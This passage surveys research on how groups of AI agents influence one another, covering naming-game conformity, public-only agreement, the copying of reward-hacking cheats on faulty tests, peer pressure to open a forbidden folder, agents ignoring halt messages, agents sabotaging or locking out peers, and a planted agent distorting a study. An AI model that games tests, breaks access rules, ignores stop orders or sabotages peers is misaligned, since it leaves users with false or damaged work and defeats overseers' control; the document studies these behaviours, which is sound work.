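The populations so far consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) made each population from three models of the same family, with eight agents of each model. They used seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5, Gemini and Gemma 4. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja".

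The researchers changed the naming game so that only one agent speaks in each interaction. The listener adds the label it hears to its memory, which holds 20 labels, and drops the oldest one. At the start, each agent's memory contains 20 copies of its own model's label. The prompt doesn't mention points or ask the agents to agree, and agents can't tell which model is speaking.

In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, the middle model's came second and the weakest model's came last. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of 108 trials, against 33% expected by chance. In contests between two models, Claude Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 trials and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 32 of 48. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their trials, so none was clearly dominant.

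Minegishi and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the majority force. They give each model an assertion strength, w, which measures how much it exaggerates the majority in its memory. If 60% of an agent's memory is one label, the agent outputs that label 60% of the time when w = 0. The smallest Gemma 4 model has w = 2.52 and outputs it about 72% of the time, while the largest has w = 3.44 and outputs it about 77% of the time. The larger model is therefore more consistent, and its label survives longer while the other agents are still switching labels.

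The researchers picture the population as a ball rolling over a landscape with one valley for each label. The height of the landscape is the energy:

E = −½ × (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃²)

Here x₁ is the average probability that an agent says the first label, and w₁ is the assertion strength of the model that started with it. The other labels follow the same pattern. If everyone uses one label, its x is 1 and the others are 0, so the valley for that label has a depth of w/2. For Gemma 4 the depths are 1.72, 1.59 and 1.26, from the largest model's label to the smallest's. An even mix of labels is much higher, at −0.51. The ball tends to roll towards the deepest valley, but chance can push it into another one.

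This picture summarises the results better than it explains them. The researchers estimated w from the same trials it is meant to explain, so the match is not an independent prediction. The picture also assumes that a label always has the strength of the model that introduced it, even after other models start repeating it. When the smallest model's label won, in 7% to 9% of trials, the energy fell in only 42% to 72% of rounds, depending on the family, so the ball often rolled uphill. Most of this problem goes away if each agent's strength applies to whatever it says, but then all the valleys have the same depth and the picture no longer predicts a winner.

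The clear advantage of stronger models is surprising because Laustsen and colleagues found in pairwise tests that a model's size was a poor predictor of its influence. The results may differ partly because the models in those tests favored certain answers and read each other's explanations. A model choosing between meaningless labels has nothing to evaluate, so its choice depends only on its tendency to repeat what is in its memory.

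Repetition could also turn a small difference into a large one. The pairwise tests recorded a single reply, while the models exchanged labels for up to 60 rounds. A gap of a few percentage points in how often two models repeat the majority label might go unnoticed in one exchange but still determine the final outcome.

The starting memories probably help the stronger model too, because a model that sticks closely to its memory gains the most from having 20 copies of its own label there. In the Gemma 4 populations of 24, the largest model won 42% of trials when memories held six labels and 83% when they held 20.

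Neither study tests these explanations directly. An experimenter could do so by putting the models from the pairwise tests into the naming game, then letting them add reasons to their labels.

The result suggests that when a developer combines a strong model with cheaper ones, the team's file names and formats may shift towards those the strong model tends to use. This is often harmless. But the label that prevailed was no better than the others, so when a team converges on its strongest model's choice, that is not evidence that the choice is good.

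### Groups that stall or agree only in public

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) provides some evidence that agents don't agree easily, even when agreement is their goal. Its agents played a game whose whole purpose was to agree on a number, and no agent had a stake in which number it was. By contrast, De Marzo told PsyPost that adding goals or rewards would be expected to make coordination easier (Dolan, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026).

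Groups often failed to reach a valid agreement even when every member was honest, and larger groups failed more often. Adding a few "Byzantine" agents, which can act in any way, including dishonestly, made failure more common. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and subtle corruption of the agreed number was less common.

Agreeing on a number is probably harder than choosing between two letters, because there are many more options, and agents have to finish the process as well as favor the same value. An unreliable agent in such a group may do more damage by preventing a decision than by leading the others to a bad one. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo says that the majority-following results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

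Agents can also agree in public when their prompts give them a different private opinion. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put 20 agents into discussions of policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose the policy and four of them reasons to support it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not speak against the policy in public.

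Part of this result comes from the prompt, which told opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and that most of the others seemed to support the policy. When YS reran the test without either line, average conformity fell from 85% to 72%, but the change varied widely by model. Conformity fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, barely moved for Kimi-K2.7 and rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

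YS concludes that the remaining conformity comes from the interaction itself and rules out instruction-following. That seems too strong, because the agents' prompts also described who had endorsed the policy, and YS had asked for descriptions that made dissent socially risky. The shorter version apparently kept that text. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that avoided taking sides was scored the same as one that praised the policy. The private "belief" was only a line in the prompt, so the experiment tests how agents play a reluctant colleague as much as how they hide their views.

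YS then added a message from one dissenter, who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. This result is not very surprising, because one agent speaking once is a far weaker influence than a committed minority that repeats its choice in every meeting.

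The content of the dissenter's message strongly affected the success rate for some models. When the dissenter claimed that several people had privately shared its concerns, the rate rose from 9% to 47% with Llama and from 48% to 64% with GPT-4o. Citing an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy worked less well, with rates of 36% for Llama and 25% for GPT-4o, although 80% was the true figure. Kimi-K2.7 agents didn't change course in any scenario, whichever message they read.

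## Following what a peer does rather than what it says

The dissenters in YS's discussions tried to influence the other agents by speaking up. An agent can also influence its teammates just by acting where they can see it. This is most worrying when the agent breaks a rule, because its teammates may conclude that they can break it too.

An agent can follow a peer's example without being asked to do anything. The formula for the leader effect works for examples as well as proposals. For an example, it compares how often agents do x after seeing a peer do x with how often they do it otherwise. The experiments below also measure changed action, the third rung of the ladder, because the agents submit code or open files instead of picking an answer.

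### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a task's test without doing what the task asks. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that their design and predictions were fixed in advance. Each agent worked on a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that passed it.

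The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it plays. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The results below are for that model unless another is named.

Agents in a team could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Each entry usually had a label, "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Code that cheated was therefore normally labeled as accepted, and honest work as rejected.

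When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Some of that gap may come from agents independently making the same choice, because teammates worked on the same problem. If a problem makes cheating easy or tempting, an agent is more likely both to see a cheat in the record and to cheat on its own initiative.

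In most of the experiments, Vaid avoided this problem by planting the first cheat. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in a planted record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The leader effect of a single cheat is therefore 52, 77 and 41 percentage points, much larger than the effect of one dissenting peer in most of the scripted-peer experiments.

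The 44% baseline for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents with no teammates, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A developer could therefore cause a lot of cheating just by describing how the grading works, without any bad example.

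Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models resist bad examples, however. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then showed those models' code to other models. After three to ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51% to 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 30% of the cases where its first attempt had failed and it could try again.

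### Acceptance, rejection and warnings

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", though they copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted". In another of Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record of an accepted cheat was followed by a line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized.

Vaid also replaced the automatic label with the judgement of a reviewer agent that read the code. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated (34%). Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is hard to judge, because this experiment had no group with an empty record. In other experiments, the cheating rate in such groups ranged from 0% to 44%, depending partly on the instructions, so some of the 59 might have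 cheated anyway. The 34% rate is also far below the rates that followed an accepted cheat.

Agents cheated less when an honest teammate warned them, but the cheater's recommendation added nothing to the effect of its example. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When the cheater also recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 did. When an honest agent instead posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 did.

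The warning worked much less well when the cheat was labelled "accepted". In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when there was an "accepted" label, and 20% did when there was no label. Without labels, a second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

### How far a cheat spreads

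For a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Each agent saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels.

On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

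The planted cheater probably didn't prompt all of this cheating. About 21 of the 191 other agents in each network (11%) cheated in the first round, but only six agents were neighbours of the planted cheater, so most of them seem to have cheated before seeing another agent do it. They may have been reacting to failure. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the tests, and none did when the record was empty.

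Vaid found no cheating among 3,055 agents on a second problem. Whether a cheat spreads therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and the rise from 11% to 30% comes from only one problem.

Hu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the problem matters. They studied chains in which each agent sees k submissions that passed the tests, taken from the agent before it. They define a propagation factor:

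R = k × θ / u

Here θ is the probability that an agent adopts the cheat when exactly one of its k examples is a cheat, and u is the probability that it passes when none of them is a cheat. As long as cheats are rare, they become more common along the chain if R is above 1 and die out if R is below 1.

Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. On an easy problem with u = 0.8, R is about 0.6, and the cheat dies out because honest solutions crowd it out of the examples. On a hard problem with u = 0.25, R is 2 and the cheat spreads. The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and that nobody cheats without an example. The second assumption clearly fails in some of Vaid's experiments, but it still seems right that bad examples are more dangerous where good ones are scarce.

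### Arguments that backfire

The cheater's recommendation made no difference to Vaid's agents. In a test by the security company Check Point, arguments for breaking a rule made an agent less likely to break it. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes the test. An agent on a finance team needed a file to write a report, but its instructions prohibited opening the folder that contained the file. The agent could obey the rule by reporting the problem and asking for help.

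Ten scripted teammates posted updates to a shared board, which the agent checked before every step. In some runs, they pushed the agent to open the folder. In others, teammates first agreed with the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same. The two sets of runs below had different baselines.

| What the teammates did | Baseline violations (%) | Violations with messages (%) |
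|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban was over and that several of them had read the file | 33 | 11 |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 33 | 9 |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33 | 17 |
| One teammate changed course | 33 | 48 |
| Eight teammates changed course | 44 | 98 |

The fairest comparison is between the arguments and one teammate's change of course, because they share a baseline. The arguments lowered violations by 16 to 24 points, and the change of course raised them by 15. The jump to 98% also reflects the influence of a large majority.

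Check Point ran this test itself, on one unnamed model in one scenario. It tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes the test very sensitive to small influences. A model that almost never opened the folder when working alone might not have changed its behavior much.

An agent reading a message board sees only words, so the result is also not quite a contrast between words and deeds. The insistent teammates claimed that several of them had already read the file, which is an example of a sort, and violations still fell. The difference seems to be whether the teammates were pushing the agent. When one teammate told the agent that it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". A model trained to resist being talked out of its instructions might recognise that it should resist an argument like this, but not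 that it should resist a colleague's routine status update. The test doesn't show whether the teammates' change of mind mattered, because teammates that had ignored the rule from the start might have been just as influential, or less.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found a similar reaction to open pressure from users. They gave 12 models the role of a purchasing chatbot, with a regulation that favoured certified suppliers costing almost twice as much as the others. When users announced that they were overriding the rule, models often refused. An urgent deadline worked much better, reducing compliance to 9% or less in every model when enforcement was weak and there was no further instruction to obey the law. Agents therefore don't resist all verbal pressure. A deadline may work because it looks like a fact about the situation rather than an attempt to defeat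 the rule.

Giving models a proposal rather than an example can also affect different models in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues had a cheating agent influence other models through either three pieces of its code or a written plan for them to carry out. The table gives the percentage of submissions that cheated.

| Model | After three code examples | After a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 13.3 |
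| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.0 | 12.9 |

The order reverses between the columns, although they are not perfectly comparable because some of the plans contained no cheat. This may be because the weaker models couldn't work out from the code how the cheat worked but could follow a plan that spelled it out. For a team with cheap subagents, bad instructions from the orchestrator may be a bigger risk than bad examples.

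Arguments can also make an example more effective. Hu and colleagues found that, on hard problems, one kind of cheat became more common as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed code along a chain, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. These comments explained what the code was for rather than urging the next agent to break a rule, so they may not have triggered the resistance that Check Point saw.

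### What an agent learns from an example

Vaid favors the explanation that models treat acceptance as permission. The instructions still contain the ban, but the accepted cheat suggests that whoever runs the project doesn't apply it strictly. This fits both the large effect of the labels and the finding that the sentence about grading caused cheating when there was no example to copy.

Vaid looked for the same effect inside Llama 3.1 8B using a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, so this result adds little to the experiments with labels.

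Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", which permission can't explain. They may have copied it because their honest solutions kept failing and the example gave them working code. Even an anonymous snippet of a cheat raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But learning a method doesn't explain Check Point's result, because the agent already knew how to open a folder.

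Agents might also have learned that nobody enforces the rule. Okamoto and colleagues tested something close to this by telling their chatbots what had happened to a peer. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models. News that a peer had been fined raised compliance sharply in some models, from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models clearly respond to enforcement, and news of an escape may have had little effect on models that already broke the rule most of the time.

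Weak enforcement is a poor explanation for much of the copying in Vaid's experiments. After the audit, agents could see that the cheater had been caught and penalised, and 68% still copied it. The reviewer also caught nearly every cheat. Weak enforcement is harder to rule out for Check Point's agent. Eight colleagues opened a forbidden folder and carried on working, which suggests both that the rule has lapsed and that nobody punishes violations. An experiment could separate these two explanations by having the teammates report a punishment or a manager confirm that the rule still applies.

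The agents may instead have changed their minds about the task, not the rule. Seeing an accepted submission might have led them to think that the strange answer in the faulty test was the intended one. When Vaid added a note that the test was known to be faulty, gpt-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra did so 32% of the time instead of 61%. The note had less effect on gpt-5.6-luna, which still copied the cheat 81% of the time, compared with 95% without the note. Some of the copying by the first two models may therefore have been an honest mistake about the task, although the note could also have reminded them of the rule.

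It is also unclear how much the peer matters. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect may come from having a successful cheat in the context, whoever wrote it. This resembles the finding that most conformity on multiple-choice questions occurs even when the suggested answer isn't attributed to a speaker.

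If an example changes what an agent believes about the rule, it should also affect what the agent does on other problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen the example. But most of the agents that saw the example had presumably cheated on the first problem too, so they may have been continuing their own behaviour. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%.

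### Influence missing from the stated reasons

Check Point's agent broke the rule more than 400 times. When eight teammates changed course, it broke the rule 98% of the time, compared with a baseline of 44%, so the teammates probably caused more than half of the violations in that condition. However, the agent never named a teammate as a reason for any of its violations.

Some agents do mention what their peers did. Vaid's agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their reasoning, and some agents in a real incident at OpenAI wrote that their peers were "doing it". An accepted label may be easier to present as a justification than the fact that others broke the rule. Models also differ in how readily they admit their peers' influence, as Weng and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

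An agent can acknowledge breaking a rule without revealing why. In Okamoto and colleagues' study, 96% of 6,743 violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation. A supervisor who reads an agent's logs may therefore catch many violations but blame the wrong cause, such as a badly worded rule, when the agent was copying a colleague. Rerunning the task without the colleague's messages is a more reliable way to identify the cause.

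## Do groups of agents abandon a task together?

A group of agents that abandons its task leaves the user with unfinished work, and if every agent stops, there may be none left to report it. No published experiment seems to test directly whether a leader can get a group to abandon its task, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments designed to measure something else.

### What a direct test needs

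A direct test needs a live group with a real task and a leader who proposes stopping before the task is finished. It also needs matched groups in which nobody proposes stopping, because agents sometimes stop of their own accord. The result is the leader effect from earlier, applied to stopping:

abandonment effect = P(group stops | leader proposes stopping) − P(group stops | nobody proposes it)

The experimenter also has to record what the agents do, because an agent can agree to stop and then keep editing files. Many single agents finish a task even after a message tells them to halt. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent such a message to agents running on six models, and they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials.

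Ideally, an experiment would use two versions of the task, one that the group can finish and one that it can't. Groups that quit at the leader's suggestion only when the task is impossible are taking good advice, while groups that quit just as often when they could finish it are deferring to the leader.

Each of the experiments described so far lacks at least one of these parts. The ones with scripted peers didn't use a live group. Anthropic's game-building swarms were live and some had a CEO, but the CEO's role was to assign work. The AI Village's abandoned debate week happened in a public deployment with no matched group for comparison. Developers also test groups of agents before releasing a model. Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5, but testing how well agents divide work doesn't measure whether they would abandon it together.

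### A lead that stops one agent

The closest experiment is in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. In one environment, each of four agents had to fix a faulty pull request for its own user and get it merged before a release deadline. The pull requests had to pass automated tests on shared machines, and there wasn't time to test them all. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the tests needed 130 minutes on a single machine and the deadline was 105 minutes away, so the best plan was for one agent to stop.

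Some teams had an extra agent as lead, and every agent on those teams knew the release manager's order of priority. In one version, the lead's notes also told it to drop the lowest-priority pull request in its first post, so that the agent responsible for that request would not start any tests. The table shows the value of the merged work as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan, averaged over the three scenarios.

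| Team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lead, no priority order | 81 | 78 |
| Lead, everyone knows the order | 76 | 83 |
| Lead, everyone knows the order, lead stops the last agent | 97 | 97 |
| No lead, agents know the order | 96 | 83 |
| No lead, agents know the order and that the last one must stop | 81 | 98 |

The second and third rows come close to the comparison in the formula, because those teams differ only in whether the lead tells an agent to stop. Telling an agent to stop raised the value by about 20 points with Opus 5 and 14 with Sonnet 5. In the hardest scenario, it brought both teams to at least 95% of the best plan. The fourth agent presumably stopped using the test machine in most runs, because the teams could hardly have reached that level otherwise.

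This is still not a test of abandonment. Paliskara and colleagues report the value of the release but not how often the agent stood down, and they ran the version with the lead's cut only five times per scenario. The lead stopped one agent so that the other three could finish. The agents also had permission to drop work, because they were told in their notes to let the least critical work slip and that missing the release was a normal outcome.

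Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they knew the order. They did worse when they also had a rule that the last agent must stop, perhaps because the rule moved on to the next agent if time still looked short, so more agents stopped than had to. Sonnet 5 agents seemed to need to be told explicitly who should stop.

The number of tokens required may be one reason nobody has run the full test. An Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens in a single run of the benchmark's 74 scenarios (which don't include the pull requests), or roughly 46 million per scenario. Suppose an experimenter ran 20 teams with the proposal and 20 without, and none of the second group stopped. At least five of the first group would have to stop for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At 46 million tokens each, the 40 runs would use about 1.8 billion tokens to detect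 a fairly large effect, though a shorter task would use fewer.

### Stopping without a leader

Another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments shows why the matched groups matter. Each agent managed one researcher's computing jobs overnight, and the jobs shared a budget that was too small for all of them. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action during the night in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent did anything in the last third of the night.

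No agent had proposed stopping. If a leader had done so early in the night, an observer could easily have thought it caused the silence that followed. The jobs started automatically, so an idle agent had not exactly abandoned them, but they used up the budget without finishing. In this environment, adding a lead to the Claude teams raised their scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 points out of 100.

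*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested whether agents give up more readily when they can see their peers. It adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait and get two. Every simulated minute, each agent chose to wait or eat. Eating earned one point and ended the game for that agent, and waiting until the end earned two. Only some agents could see what the others had chosen.

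The experiment covered 19,200 agent runs, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Being able to see peers raised the odds of giving up in any given minute by about 28%. This is the kind of matched comparison a direct test needs, but the effect is small compared with that of the characters the agents played. Agents playing a child had 66 times the odds of giving up of those playing an adult. About half of the agents that ate did so at the very start, presumably before they had seen anyone else give up. When Manakina and colleagues removed the characters from the prompt, almost every agent waited, and the gap between agents that could see peers and those that couldn't narrowed.

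So peers can make giving up somewhat more likely, at least for one small model that already has a reason to give up. But the game had no leader, and an agent that ate the marshmallow chose a smaller reward that the game offered rather than failing a user.

### Three agents with incompatible jobs

Anthropic's migration experiment, in which three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program in three different languages, has a real task and a record of actions. Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Each agent had its own machine, the program ran on a fourth, and each episode lasted four hours. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

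- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the shared machine.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

All the models first assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work. Still, 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologised in notes or commit messages, cleaned up the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

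The 98% counts truces, and agents can reach a truce without abandoning their tasks. All three agents can pause and wait for a human, after which each could still resume its task. A truce can also take the form of the performance contests described earlier, after which the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for. Anthropic observed these contests in "several episodes" with Mythos 5 but doesn't give a number, so the share of truces in which a user's task was abandoned is unknown.

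The truce figure counts episodes, not proposals, so it isn't an adoption rate either. An episode in which two agents rejected five offers and accepted the sixth would count the same as one in which they accepted the first. Some of the truces with Mythos 5 also came after one agent had already won by force and then reversed what it had done. The other agents may have agreed because that agent had just shown it could exclude them, rather than because it persuaded them.

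The agents might also have made the same choice without influencing one another, since three copies of one model in nearly identical situations might all have been inclined to pause once they understood the conflict. The large differences between models fit this explanation, because they suggest that the model matters a great deal, whoever makes the proposal.

An experimenter could turn this set-up into a direct test by controlling one of the three agents. At a fixed time, that agent would propose a contest, propose a pause or say nothing, and the experimenter would record what the other two did next. The experimenter could also give each agent a separate program to rewrite, so that they had no conflict to settle. If the other two still stopped when the first one suggested it, their agreement would be much harder to defend as good judgement.

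### When standing down is good judgement

In the migration experiment, the agents could not all succeed, and carrying on would have meant more sabotage. An agent that pauses and asks a human serves its user better than one that finishes its task by damaging another agent's work. The user loses some time but learns about a conflict that only people can properly resolve.

The contests are harder to defend, although they ended the conflict and probably left a working program. The agents decided that speed should determine the language, but the users may have cared more about which language their staff could maintain. The losing agents put a promise to their peers ahead of their users, who had no part in making it. The agents could have run the same contest and sent the results to their users as a recommendation.

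The two cases differ mostly in whether the user gets to decide, but also in whether the task could still have succeeded. Stopping an impossible job early saves the user money, but an agent that drops a feasible job because a peer sounds tired of it has failed its user, even if it sends a polite note.

Agents working alone are not very good at judging when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should complete and one it should leave alone. No model reached 60% on the paired score, and accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher on the tasks the models should complete. The models found it especially hard to notice that they lacked information. A team could therefore benefit a lot from following a leader that correctly proposes to stop and ask.

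Agents can also settle for less than the task requires without encouragement from peers. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. In most cases where Sonnet 5's agents missed a patient's deadline, they had offered an alternative, such as a place on the waitlist or self-care advice. Stricter instructions, including a rule against such alternatives, raised the success rate from 65% to 92%.

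The wording of an instruction can affect whether an agent that stops also asks for help. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), agents had to repair software that could not pass its tests honestly, because one test was wrong and the agents were not allowed to change it. When the instructions marked the tests as frozen and out of scope, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 53 runs. When they instead told it to stop if it found a faulty test, it referred the problem in only 6 of 28 runs. It respected the tests in both cases, but an agent that raises the problem serves a user better than one that just ends the session.

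Zhang also put teams of three agents on these tasks with a shared message board. The agents usually checked a peer's claim for themselves before acting on it. This is roughly how agents should follow one another when a task really is impossible, because they respond to evidence they can verify. In teams made up of three different models, the members contributed in different ways, such as diagnosing the fault, reminding the others of the rule or referring the problem to a human.

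Agents can also show restraint together after one warns another. Bau Lab (2026) documented one case in which an agent called Doug noticed repeated attempts at manipulation and warned another agent, Mira. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to. This is a single case, but a measure that counted every refusal to continue as harmful following would score it as a failure.

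### One dissenter among six agents

Every agent in the migration experiment was at odds with every other, whereas *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment with a single dissenter in a team of six. The agents, all running on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, had to run a computer study of random networks and write a report for publication. One agent, the coordinator, assigned three others to run simulations, one to analyse the results and one to audit everybody's work. Who got which role changed from run to run.

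In six of the 11 runs, one agent also had secret instructions to distort the study. The instructions presented the distortions as scientific standards and told the agent to insist on them even if the coordinator objected. The other five runs were controls with no such agent.

When the rest of the team noticed a distortion, they always objected at first. What they did next varied:

- **They accepted it.** As the analyst, the dissenter answered the auditor's objection by documenting what it had done. The auditor checked that the altered figures were consistent with each other and approved them.
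- **They isolated it.** In one run where the dissenter ran simulations, the coordinator pressed it six times to fix its work, and it refused. The analyst then left its data out, and the team submitted an incomplete study.
- **They overrode it.** In another run, the coordinator wrote a script that kept replacing the dissenter's work, and the dissenter wrote one to change the results back.

The dissenter did the most damage as the auditor, a role that gave it a reason to go into everyone's code. It didn't persuade the other agents, who reversed its changes, but it kept putting them back, and the final data were distorted.

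The incomplete study is the closest any of these teams came to abandoning the task. Nobody suggested giving up, and the other agents finished their parts. The team dropped about a third of the study because the alternative was to publish false results. That seems like the right decision if they told the reader what was missing.

The coordinator in this experiment had the authority to assign roles, but its direct orders had no effect on the dissenter. Because the dissenter had instructions to resist, this is weak evidence of how an ordinary subagent would respond. The experiment had only 11 runs on one small model, which isn't enough to estimate how often a team would accept, isolate or override a dissenter. The write-up also doesn't compare how complete the control teams' studies were, so we can't tell how much unfinished work the dissenter caused.

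The team accepted distortions more readily when the dissenter openly defended them as sound method than when it made them without explanation, a finding that deserves a larger test. A proposal to stop work might also be accepted more readily if it is presented as sound method. "We should pause until the data have been validated" sounds responsible whether or not the data need validating, and an auditor that only checks whether a decision is documented would let it through.

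### Talk of collective action

If agents stopped work together, it would be something like a strike, and there is some evidence that models will at least write about striking. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether tedious work changes the political views models express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document.

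The manager quickly accepted the summary in half the sessions, and in the other half rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manners and whether workers who performed poorly might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, the model answered a survey about politics and wrote tweets and an opinion piece about its experience.

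After the repeated rejections, all three models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. The shift was largest for Sonnet, which also became more supportive of labour unions. Rude managers and unfair pay made no big difference. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the overworked models from the others.

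One objection is that the prompts elicit this language. A model asked whether it supports unions will say something about unions, and a request for an opinion piece about a frustrating job invites complaints. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models with easy work got the same questions. But the story itself could account for the difference between the two groups, because a long exchange with an unreasonable manager resembles many accounts of bad jobs in the training data, and a model may continue it the way those accounts do. The Wire makes this objection, describing the results as a reflection of human debates. The researchers largely agree that the models are playing a role, and they also found signs in the text that models knew they were in an experiment.

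A role can still matter to a developer if the model acts on it, but the study doesn't show that the model does. It measured opinions and reports no refusals, slower work or attempts to organise the other workers, who apparently existed only in the scenario. In Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall says the lab still wants to connect the attitudes to "actual behavior".

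The models' notes suggest that the connection could be weak. When the researchers asked for advice to a future instance, one Gemini model warned of arbitrary rules and "the feeling of having no voice". It told its successor to look for a way to raise complaints and, if there was none, to "simply execute the task as given". In a smaller follow-up, models that read notes from overworked predecessors expressed less faith in the system even when their own work was easy. Agents can therefore pass on a grievance in writing, which a collective refusal would require.

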